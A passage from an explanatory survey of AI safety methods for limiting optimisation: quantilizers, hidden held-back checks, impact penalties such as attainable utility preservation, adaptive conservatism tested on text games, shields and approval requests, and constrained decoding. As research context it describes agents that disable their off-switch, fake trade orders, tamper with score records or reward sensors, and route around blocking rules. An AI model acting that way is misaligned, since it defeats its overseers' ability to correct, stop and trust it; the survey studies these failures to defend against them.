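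Demski argues that an agent that is unsure of its goal has little reason to hedge. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that its designers want paperclips and a 50% chance that they want staples. If paperclips are slightly cheaper to make, it maximises expected utility by making only paperclips. It might look for an object that works as both, but if that object is too expensive, it will gamble on one of the two. By Demski's first estimate, a hypothesis needs a probability above one half to guarantee that the agent considers it at all.

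One reply in the same discussion was that this depends on value growing in proportion to resources. If the designers' utility collapses when an essential ingredient is missing, the expected loss from leaving it out is enormous, so the agent will keep it even if the probability that it is essential is fairly low. Demski accepted that assumptions of this kind could help. It seems right that designers who know their values are fragile should build in that assumption, though they need to know roughly what the essential ingredients are.

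Demski also notes that overcoming an opponent seems to require choosing at random. A quantilizer does this, but an agent aiming for a single calculated percentile doesn't. Demski doesn't regard quantilizers as the final answer, but thinks that in any good answer, as in quantilizers, greater certainty about the utility function should justify stronger optimisation.

Designers could combine the two approaches. Where they have audited many options and the errors look regular, they can use Bayes' rule to correct the scores before ranking the options. Above the highest score they have properly checked, they have little basis for a correction and good reason to remove the options. This sets the upper cutoff by what they have audited rather than at a round number such as the 99th percentile, and they could raise it after further audits.

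### Checking the top instead of discarding it

An upper cutoff removes excellent plans along with those that exploit the score. Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) proposes a way to examine the top plan before discarding it. Machine-learning engineers face a similar problem when a model fits its training data suspiciously well. They test it on data they held back, and if it does well there too, it has probably learned a real pattern.

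To do the same with a goal, the designers describe what they want in more ways than necessary, including properties of the result, properties of a sensible plan and things that should be true afterwards. They give the AI only some of these descriptions to optimise and keep the rest for checking. If the goal is a cup of coffee on the desk within five minutes, the held-back conditions might be that the plan uses the kitchen kettle, makes no loud noise and doesn't change how many people are expected to visit the building. An ordinary plan would meet these conditions without being optimised for them, so a plan that meets the stated goal but fails them probably exploits a loophole.

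The designers of the stock-trading AI might ask it for profit and withhold the condition that it must intend nearly all its orders to be filled. An agent that fakes orders would fail this condition, but one that finds a truly undervalued company would meet it, however high its score, whereas a percentile cutoff would have removed both agents.

The method is weaker than it looks if the designers rewrite the goal each time a plan fails, because they gradually make the held-back conditions part of the training. It fails more seriously if the AI knows about the check, because a capable planner would then look for a plan that passes the conditions dishonestly.

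Gillen's answer is to build the check into the goal itself, so that the agent pursues the goal if it is correctly specified and otherwise shuts down. The agent decides which to do by working out what plan it would have made without the check and testing that plan against the held-back conditions. It should have an incentive to keep the test accurate, because it needs the result to choose correctly. As a precaution, the designers give shutting down the higher utility, so that if the agent does tamper with the test, it will do so in favour of shutting down. The method requires the agent to simulate its own planning without the simulated planner learning about the check. Gillen considers that feasible, since game-playing programs already predict opponents who don't know they are being simulated, but nobody has tested it in a capable system.

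A reader objected that people want AIs to find clever and unexpected solutions, and that nothing in the structure of a plan separates these from loopholes, since we call a surprising plan clever if we like the result. Gillen replied that a loophole exploits a gap between the stated goal and the real one, and that information about the real goal can reveal this. The two largely agreed that checking for conditions the designers actually care about, such as not making a loud noise, has no downside, but that checking for features of the solution they expected, such as using the kettle in the kitchen, will also reject better solutions they hadn't thought of.

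## Removing options because of their impact

An upper cutoff removes options whose scores look too good to trust, but an option with an ordinary score can still do enormous damage. Suppose a trading AI makes a 5% profit by selling a large holding in a small company within a few minutes, and the falling price bankrupts the company. No cutoff on the score would exclude this sale, because a 5% profit is ordinary. A limit on impact, in turn, might miss options that an upper cutoff would remove. For example, the AI could find the spreadsheet that the operator uses to calculate its score and type in a huge profit. Its score would be far too high, but hardly anything else in the world would change.

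Designers therefore need a separate measure of how much an option would change the world. The Alignment Forum's entry on *low impact* describes an agent that tries to avoid disasters by avoiding large side effects in general. If its task is to paint all cars pink, it shouldn't use self-replicating nanotechnology that keeps multiplying after the cars are done. Designers don't have to foresee that particular disaster if they can define what counts as a large side effect.

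### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. Impact is measured against a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. To make that world a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

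Almost any action can eventually have a large effect. An AI that serves an unpredictable voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits could decide a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count such effects, because nobody could have predicted them. They therefore compare the probabilities of possible futures, estimated in advance, with the AI on and with it off. They describe each future by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. An AI that took over the world would probably change some of these facts. One version of the penalty is the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any complete set of values for them.

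With so many facts, that version could miss large changes. Suppose the facts are the results of 30 fair coin tosses, and the AI raises each coin's chance of landing heads to 90%. The probability of any complete sequence rises by at most about 4 percentage points, even though each coin's chance of heads rises by 40. With a billion coins, the penalty would be practically zero. Also comparing the facts one at a time would detect the change.

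A strict penalty would also stop the AI from doing anything important, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for safe exceptions. In one example, the AI recommends one of a thousand shares. If the AI is off, a random process chooses the share instead. The operators announce a win if the chosen share beats all the others, which would happen by luck one time in a thousand. The AI must keep the world similar to one in which a random choice happened to win. It may make a win more likely but may not cause other large changes.

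Another exception uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and evaluates its choices only for the case where the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so supplying a correct coordinate counts as low impact. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on, so it wouldn't suit robots that move around and see each other.

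### Choosing the baseline

The *baseline* is the situation that designers compare an action's result with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) used small grid games in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to show that a poor choice of baseline can make an agent do harm to avoid the penalty for side effects.

In one game, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may take the sushi off the belt, because the person would irreversibly change that state by eating it.

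In another example, the agent gets a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. Suppose the baseline for measuring impact is a world where the agent never acted. The vase is broken in that world, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty while the vase is intact. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

A *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. To catch delayed harm, such as from placing a vase on a conveyor belt, the designers also have to compare what would happen later. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses a stepwise baseline.

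Designers also have to decide how to measure the distance from the baseline. A simple rule asks whether the agent could get back to it, but this gives breaking one vase the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues use *relative reachability*, which counts how many possible states of the world become harder to reach:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

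Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline and |𝒮| is the number of possible states. *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can reach state *x* from *s*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. Suppose there are 100 states. If pushing a box into a corner makes 60 of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.6. If pushing it sideways makes only 5 unreachable, the penalty is 0.05.

In tests that averaged 20 runs for each design, relative reachability with a stepwise baseline produced the desired behaviour in all three games. The method was practical only because the games were tiny. The exact calculation covers every pair of states, and the agent had a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if it did nothing.

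### Keeping other goals within reach

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which measures impact in terms of goals instead of states. The agent has a main task and a set of *auxiliary* goals, which can be random. It doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals, but it receives a penalty for any action that changes how well it *could* pursue them. Breaking a machine, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including some that the designers care about but forgot to mention.

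The formula uses *Q-values*. As the podcast AXRP (2021) explains, a Q-value measures how well you can achieve a goal if you take a certain action in your current situation. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's adjusted reward for action *a* in state *s* is

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R* is the reward for the main task, and each *Q*ᵢ belongs to one auxiliary goal. The designers choose λ, the severity of the penalty. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units in which they measure the auxiliary goals.

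Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with Q-values of 5, 3 and 2 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a box into a corner lowers the second from 3 to 1, a change of 2 out of a total of 10. With a λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.134. Pushing the box sideways lowers the second only to 2.9, for a penalty of about 0.007. If the sideways route reaches a reward of 1 two steps later, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.4%, the delay lowers the reward by about 0.008. Together, these two losses are smaller than 0.134, so the agent takes the longer route, although nobody specified that the box matters.

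The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains why, using the example of an agent that is about to be switched off. After shutdown it couldn't achieve any of its goals, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would let it disable the switch.

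Turner compared several versions in five grid games:

| Agent | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Doesn't block a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
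| Penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Full AUP used a perfect model of the game to look several steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off-switch. It had two steps to do so, so it could do nothing for one step and still keep itself on. If being on is worth 1 per step and later steps count slightly less, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch was tiny because it depended on the difference between these values. Comparing the two futures after several steps of doing nothing fixes this, because by then the agent is off in the future where it didn't disable the switch.

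The auxiliary goals didn't have to resemble the designers' real goal. Turner normally used 30 random goals, but in one game five were enough. The games had very few objects, though, so a random goal was quite likely to involve the object that mattered.

### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a harder test made up of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread in complicated ways. The first agents trained on it scored well but caused large side effects.

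Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded an agent for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The reward did not depend on green cells. They measured side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent.

The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal in different situations, then 3.9 million steps learning the main task while the penalty's weight, λ, rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without an impact penalty. Most results were averaged over four sets of eight levels, with five runs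 on each set.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The extra reward in two of the tasks is surprising, because a penalty ought to make an agent worse at its job. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty happened to guide learning. A perfectly trained agent couldn't gain reward this way.

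A much simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, reduced side effects more than AUP did in the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, the agent with this simpler penalty usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest in a changing world, which is also the more realistic case.

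The agents were tested on the levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment with a new level every time, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO, though more than it had with eight levels. The method was also sensitive to λ. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### A hard threshold or a penalty

Designers can forbid every option with an impact above a threshold, or they can subtract a penalty from the score. Here is an invented example for the trading AI:

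| Plan | Score | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.45 | 1 |
| Buy sound companies | 0.80 | 3 |
| Crash the market | 1.00 | 50 |

With an impact threshold of 10, the highest-scoring plan still allowed is to buy sound companies. A penalty of 0.1 for each unit of impact leads to the same choice. The four plans then total 0, 0.35, 0.50 and −4, and the 0.50 is for buying sound companies.

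The two methods differ if the crash scores 10 instead of 1. The threshold still forbids it, but the penalty lowers its total only to 5, so the agent causes the crash. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task score but not the penalty. A goal such as making one paperclip already has a capped score.

A threshold has the opposite weakness, because no benefit can justify going over it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes forbids it to break eggs, no matter how valuable the omelette is. A penalty can allow the agent to break eggs and still discourage it from breaking a vase to save a few seconds. A threshold also gives the agent no reason to be careful below the limit. With a threshold of 10, the agent would accept an impact of 9 instead of 3 for any increase in score, however small.

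Recent proposals include both penalties and thresholds. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference action, so an effective medical treatment can score lower than a less harmful one. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) first removes every action that is unacceptable for the people affected, then lets the agent pursue its own objective among the rest. It contrasts this with work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who put the task first and reduce side effects only as far as a fixed loss of performance allows. For catastrophes, designers should apply the threshold first, because a high enough score could otherwise outweigh the harm. They can still add a penalty to discourage smaller harms.

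### Starting severe and relaxing the penalty

Nobody knows the right value of λ in advance. Turner suggests starting with a severe penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful. With the four plans above, suppose the designers start with a λ of 1 per unit of impact and halve it each time. At 1 and 0.5 the agent does nothing. At 0.25 it buys the index fund, and at 0.125 it buys sound companies. It continues to buy sound companies for four more halvings and causes the crash only at about 0.004. Designers who stop at the first useful result, the index fund, are therefore six halvings away from the crash.

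They can show that such a margin exists without listing every plan. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, some useful plan scores 0.5 with an impact of 3, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 30. The useful plan beats doing nothing if the penalty per unit of impact is below 0.5/3, or about 0.167. A catastrophe scores at most 0.5 more than the useful plan and has at least 27 more impact, so it can beat that plan only if the penalty is below 0.5/27, or about 0.019. If the penalty is between these values, the agent will choose a plan that is better than doing nothing and isn't a catastrophe. The range is wide enough for at least three halvings of the penalty.

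The argument depends heavily on the impact measure. If it wrongly gives the market crash an impact of 4, the agent in the first example still buys the index fund when the penalty is 0.25. But if the designers hope for more and halve the penalty again, the agent crashes the market. Armstrong and Levinstein warned of this kind of jump, where designers might take a million steps with no result and then go straight to a dangerous one. They also doubt that a safe range always exists. Even the news that an AI did something could affect politics and future research, so their measure might count any visible action as high impact. AUP is less exposed to this problem, because news about the agent needn't change what the agent can achieve.

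The procedure is safe only if the starting penalty is severe enough to rule out every catastrophe and each reduction is small compared with the safe range. The designers must also start again if the agent becomes more capable, since it may find new plans. And the agent mustn't plan across the trials. If it knows that the designers relax the penalty whenever it does nothing, it could gain by doing nothing until the penalty is lower.

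In Turner's grid games, reaching the goal ends the game and reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the adjusted reward for finishing is 1 − λ. The agent never finishes while λ is above 1. In the game with the box, side effects returned only when λ was small. It is much less clear that useful work and catastrophe differ so widely in impact in the real world.

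### Adjusting the penalty during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the penalty change while the system is working. Several weaker AI models score each possible action and a cautious baseline action. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, multiplied by λ. After each action, the system updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

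Here η is the size of the adjustment, and α is the violation rate the designers will accept. In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. If α is 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.9η, and nine safe actions bring it back down. Once λ is high enough, the agent always takes the baseline action, which the designers assume is safe. So λ can't keep rising, and the long-run violation rate can't stay above α.

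The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. The results are averages over ten games of 100 steps each, and a violation counts only if the player could have avoided it.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
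|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious option | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The loosest target did not reduce reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. Sonnet 4.5 also labelled which actions were violations, so these figures omit any it missed.

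Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable penalty with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, in a grid world where wildlife is common in summer and scarce in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, the adjustable penalty led to less harm than the fixed one in summer (61 against 88) and less waiting. In winter it led to more harm (55 against 19), but the agent explored 36 cells instead of 19. They consider this the right trade-off, but it is right only if the designers want the agent to use its whole allowance of violations even when it could easily do less harm.

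They also point out that the method suits frequent, modest violations better than very rare catastrophes. The system raises λ only after observing harm, which is too late if the first violation is a market crash.

### Forbidden actions and requests for approval

Rules can replace a general measure of impact when designers know what they want to prevent. A *shield* is a separate check that blocks listed unsafe actions before the agent can carry them out. If the designers have a good model of the environment, they can work backwards from a disaster, find every state where it is unavoidable and block the actions that lead there. For a trading AI, a shield could reject any order above a certain size, whatever the order's score, so the agent couldn't break the limit for more profit.

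Alternatively, the agent can ask a person before doing anything consequential. Krakovna and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues in which designers list the features of the world that an agent may change, and the agent asks before changing any others. The person can then let the agent break eggs but not a vase. But almost any action rules out some other action, so if "consequential" is defined broadly, the agent would ask about nearly every decision, and the person would probably stop reading the requests carefully.

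The agent also has to recognise when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small language models to use software tools, partly by showing them examples of mistakes. None of the trained versions learned to ask when a new task left it unclear which contact the user meant. It is therefore safer to have a separate program require approval for certain actions, such as any payment above £1,000, than to rely on the agent's judgement.

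Caution can greatly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. In Overman and Bayati's coding tests with a possibly untrustworthy agent, a 5% target for violations cut the share of tasks solved from 29.0% to 14.3%. Always using the cautious option gave 12.0%. In a simpler version, the system used that option about two thirds of the time. These figures are for an adjustable penalty. A shield that blocks only a few rare actions should reduce performance much less, while a rule that makes the agent wait for a person could reduce it more.

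### When doing nothing is harmful

All the stepwise measures treat doing nothing as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent is driving a car on a winding road and will crash if it does nothing. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. By the same reasoning, a surgical robot would not be penalized for almost anything it did to a patient who would die if it stopped.

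Designers could use a better default, such as following the road, but they would then need a new one for each kind of task. Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations, because their games have no option to do nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a person. The reference point is how well things would go if the agent handed over every decision. This would suit the car and the operating theatre if a competent person were available in time, but it would be less useful for a trading program that has a thousandth of a second to decide.

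### When small changes add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the total impact. An AI that may trade up to £1 million at a time can move £1 billion in a thousand trades. Designers can also limit the total, but the AI will then have to stop working once it reaches that limit.

AUP's penalties add up over successive actions, but its denominator makes the total smaller when change is gradual. If each action raises everything the agent could achieve by 1% compared with doing nothing, each adds a penalty of only 0.01λ, because the denominator grows along with the agent's abilities. After 700 such actions, the agent is about a thousand times as capable, and the total penalty is 7λ. Making the same change in one step would incur a penalty of more than 1,000λ. Keeping the denominator at its starting value would remove this difference.

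Armstrong and Levinstein note that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none does alone. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but call this a patch and don't claim it solves the general problem. The patch would also be hard to arrange among rival trading firms, each of which could truthfully say that its own AI barely moves the market.

### The nearest option still allowed

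If designers block an agent's preferred plan, it may choose the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalize that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that the rules don't list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to advertising. Each rule works until the AI is capable enough to find another way. A trading AI that is forbidden to place fake orders in its own name might similarly get another program to place them.

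People often do the same when a new law passes, switching to whatever is closest to the old practice and still legal. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early example from AI: Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which played a naval war game. When the rules changed, Eurisko found new strategies close to the ones the new rules had ruled out.

According to Arbital, the problem is likely when the agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, there are too many similar options for anyone to list, and the designers can't fully specify what they value. A ban on the centre square works in noughts and crosses because there are only nine squares and no other is equivalent to it, but few real tasks have so few options and no close substitutes for the banned one.

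One reply is that the agent should learn the purpose of the rules. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase and, after its designers forbid breaking white vases, breaks a blue one. The robot should infer from a few such rules that it mustn't break any vases, and perhaps from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it mustn't imprison children. A commenter noted that image-recognition systems already generalise well from examples, since a simple rule is usually easier to learn than a list of exceptions. Another answered that the simplest rule may be the wrong one. For example, if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is a simpler rule than anything they want.

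In the LessWrong discussion of *Low impact*, one participant argues that designers needn't cover every prohibition, as long as the AI can predict what people would object to. The other doubts that designers can teach the AI the whole category of prohibitions in a way that holds up under strong optimisation and still leaves the AI free to do something important.

In a comment on the Arbital page, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that adding penalties to an explicit goal looks hopeless. He therefore expects sensible developers to use a different design, such as an agent that does what people would approve of. The response was that such an agent would probably still search for the highest-rated action at some point, and so would face the same problem.

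Arbital proposes listing what the AI *may* do instead of what it may not. A quantilizer based on human actions does something similar. If the designers block ordinary fake orders, a maximiser might always fake orders through another program instead. A quantilizer that isn't too strict would still do this only rarely if people rarely do it, because rescaling spreads the blocked options' probability over all the remaining ones.

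## Applying a cutoff to long tasks

Suppose a trader chooses one of the top 1% of human actions at each of 100 steps. The resulting plan is far rarer than a top 1% human plan. If the choices are independent, a human would produce such a run once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts. Many traders have had one excellent day, but none has had a hundred in a row, so nobody knows what such a run would lead to.

A quantilizer that works one step at a time with a *q* of 0.1 can make each action 10 times as likely as it was for the human. These ratios multiply, so a 100-step plan can become 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. For a similar reason, Cohen and colleagues tell developers to track an agent's total divergence, since the logarithms of the ratios add up from step to step.

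The designers could instead treat the whole plan as one option and keep the top tenth of human *plans*. The density ratio never exceeds 10, however long the plan is, but the agent gains much less than it would from a cutoff at every step. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of its steps' scores, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth of 100-step plans average about 17.5 points above the human mean. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions at every step averages about 175 points above it, a total that a human would reach less than once in 10⁶⁸ attempts. Designers who want results that no human plan achieves will therefore be tempted to apply the cutoff at every step.

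### When separate cutoffs are safe

The enormous density ratio is not a problem if the hidden harm of each step depends only on the action at that step, and earlier actions don't change the situations the agent meets later. Suppose a quantilizer makes 100 trades in 100 unrelated markets. The 1/*q* bound limits the expected hidden harm of each trade to 10 times the human's, and expected harms add up, so the total also stays within 10 times the human's. With the five trading options, the human's average hidden harm was 0.0227 per trade, or 2.27 for 100 trades, so the quantilizer's expected total is at most 22.7. The quantilizer may be 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the human to make a particular combination of trades, but the harm from each trade doesn't depend on the others.

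Often some harm depends on several actions in a row. Suppose it takes three particular trades in a row to corner a small market, and a human makes each of them 10% of the time. The human corners the market in one run out of 1,000, and a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 could do it every time. If the harm depends on runs of *m* actions, the quantilizer's hidden cost can be up to (1/*q*)ᵐ times the human's. With a *q* of 0.1, that is 10 times for single actions and 1,000 times for runs of three.

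Whether a limit applies to the whole policy or only to each step matters for the most worrying plans. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* suggests that a quantilizing agent may be less likely to seize control of its reward signal, because overriding the sensors may take a very deliberate sequence of actions, which would make such policies rare. A limit on the whole policy provides this protection, but much of it is lost if the limit applies only to each step, because every action in the sequence may be fairly ordinary.

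Earlier actions can also lead the agent into situations the human rarely encounters. Suppose a human trader who is out of debt borrows heavily on one day in 1,000 and, once in debt, has a 10% chance of repaying each day. The trader is then in debt about 1% of the time. If being in debt always scores higher, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 borrows on one day in 100. It then never repays, because staying in debt makes up 90% of the trader's choices in that situation and so fills the whole top tenth by score. Eventually it is in debt all the time, about 100 times as often as the trader, although it never made any single action more than 10 times as likely.

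### Blocking and rescaling at each step

A similar problem arises when designers remove options with a rule instead of a score. Suppose human plans start with A or B equally often. The rule allows 1% of the plans that start with A and 99% of those that start with B, so it allows half of all human plans.

If the designers discard the forbidden plans and rescale the probabilities of the whole plans that remain, each remaining plan becomes twice as likely. The allowed plans that start with A made up 0.5% of human behaviour, so they now make up 1%. But if the agent chooses its first action freely and the designers block and rescale only at the second step, A keeps its 50% chance, because neither first action breaks the rule. The few allowed continuations after A then share that entire 50%.

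| | Human | Rescaling whole plans | Rescaling only at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting with A | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Density ratio of an allowed plan that starts with A | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Density ratio of an allowed plan that starts with B | 1 | 2 | 1.01 |

The difference is dangerous if the rule has gaps. Suppose one human continuation in 1,000 after A is harmful but the rule fails to forbid it. Humans would carry out such a plan once in 2,000 attempts. Rescaling whole plans raises that to once in 1,000, and rescaling at the second step raises it to once in 20. Gaps would probably be common after a first step like A, where the rule forbids almost everything that people normally do next.

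Developers of language models have studied the same distortion because they often need output in a strict format, such as a database query. The usual method is *masking*, which blocks every next token that would make a valid output impossible and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with strings of five binary digits. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and every string that starts with 1. If the model is equally likely to write any string, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the mask then forces every later digit to be 0.

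*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking doesn't in general match the model's own distribution over valid outputs. To match it, the system must weight each possible next step by the chance that the rest will turn out to be allowed. Write *h* for everything that has happened so far, *p* for the original probabilities and *Q* for the corrected ones:

$$Q(a\mid h) = p(a\mid h)\,\frac{\Pr(\text{allowed}\mid h,a)}{\Pr(\text{allowed}\mid h)}$$

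In the example with A and B, the corrected chance of A is 0.5 × 0.01/0.5, or 1%. Over a whole plan, the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next, leaving the plan's original probability divided by 0.5, the chance that a human plan is allowed. Every allowed plan therefore has a density ratio of 2, the same as with rescaling whole plans.

The chance of a valid ending is hard to compute because there are so many possible continuations. The simplest way to avoid computing it is *rejection sampling*, which draws complete outputs and discards the invalid ones. It is exact, and in the example it needs only two draws per plan on average, but it becomes very slow when valid outputs are rare. The methods ASAp and CARS record dead ends and make later samples less likely to enter them. Ctrl-G pairs the language model with a simpler model for which the chance of a valid ending is easy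 to compute.

Özgü and colleagues' own method, SHIM, learns to estimate that chance. They draw 1,000 unrestricted outputs from the language model and record which ones end up valid. A small model then learns to predict validity from the next token and from the state of the program that checks the grammar. They tested SHIM on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, with Mistral-7B as the language model:

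| Method | Average KL divergence between the correct distribution and the method's | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

Özgü and colleagues limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar because it was slow. ASAp improves with more samples, so the comparison probably understates what it can do. The results were less clear on four database queries. On one of them, plain masking was closer to the correct distribution than any version of SHIM.

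*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the masked model with rewards for complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid first tokens that lead to poor endings. This suits a developer who wants good queries, but it isn't a substitute for the correction in a safety cutoff. The training favours beginnings that lead to high scores, even if a human would rarely have continued from them to an allowed plan.

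Two difficulties are worse for actions than for text. First, a trader can't take back a trade and sample again, as a program can with a bad draft, so an agent that uses rejection sampling has to simulate the rest of its plan before it acts. The result then depends on how accurate its model of the world is. Second, estimates of the chance of reaching an allowed ending are least reliable when that chance is small, which is when they matter most. If the chance from some beginning is one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 plans has a 90% chance of containing no allowed ending, and the designers can't tell that beginning from one with a chance of one in a million.

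### Choosing each action in light of the earlier ones

The same formula works for a quantilizer if "allowed" means "among the top fraction *q* of whole plans". At each step, the agent raises the probability of actions after which a human would be more likely to end up with one of those plans. The whole plan's density ratio then stays at 1/*q* even though the agent acts one step at a time.

Gillen's version of the quantilizer uses this idea. Drawing a year of actions all at once is impractical, since the agent has to react to events and good plans rarely come about that way. Gillen therefore suggests splitting the distribution over whole policies into parts:

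$$p(\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots,\pi_k) = p(\pi_1)\,p(\pi_2\mid\pi_1)\cdots p(\pi_k\mid\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{k-1})$$

The agent samples the first part, then the second part given the first, and so on. Gillen expects the result to look like quantilizing each action separately when two actions affect the hidden cost independently, and like quantilizing over pairs when the cost depends on the combination. Taylor's assumption that the steps have independent costs is then unnecessary.

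The parts don't have to be chosen in chronological order. A planner could begin with the goal, work out what has to be true shortly before it, and quantilize towards that. For example, a trading AI might first choose what to hold at the end of the year, then the quarterly changes that lead there, then the individual trades.

One reader objected that exact splits of this kind are probably rare. An agent would have to approximate them, and small errors multiply just as density ratios do. If the agent makes each of 100 actions 5% more likely than it should be, the whole plan becomes about 130 times too likely (1.05¹⁰⁰). A density ratio that should have been 10 is then about 1,300.

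Gillen hoped to prove that some approximate splits leave *q* almost unchanged, but hadn't worked on this. The fallback was to correct the approximation with rejection sampling. That looks feasible when the approximation is off by a factor of 130, because the agent would need at most about 130 draws per plan on average. With 1,000 steps and the same error per step, that limit would be about 10²¹ draws.

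### Limiting the time spent in each state

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an algorithm for *quantilal control*, which compares situations instead of plans. The algorithm applies to a *finite Markov decision process*, a model with a limited number of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty. The designers know only that the human's average penalty over time is at most *k*.

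Kosoy looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. For a policy π and a human policy σ, the guarantee is

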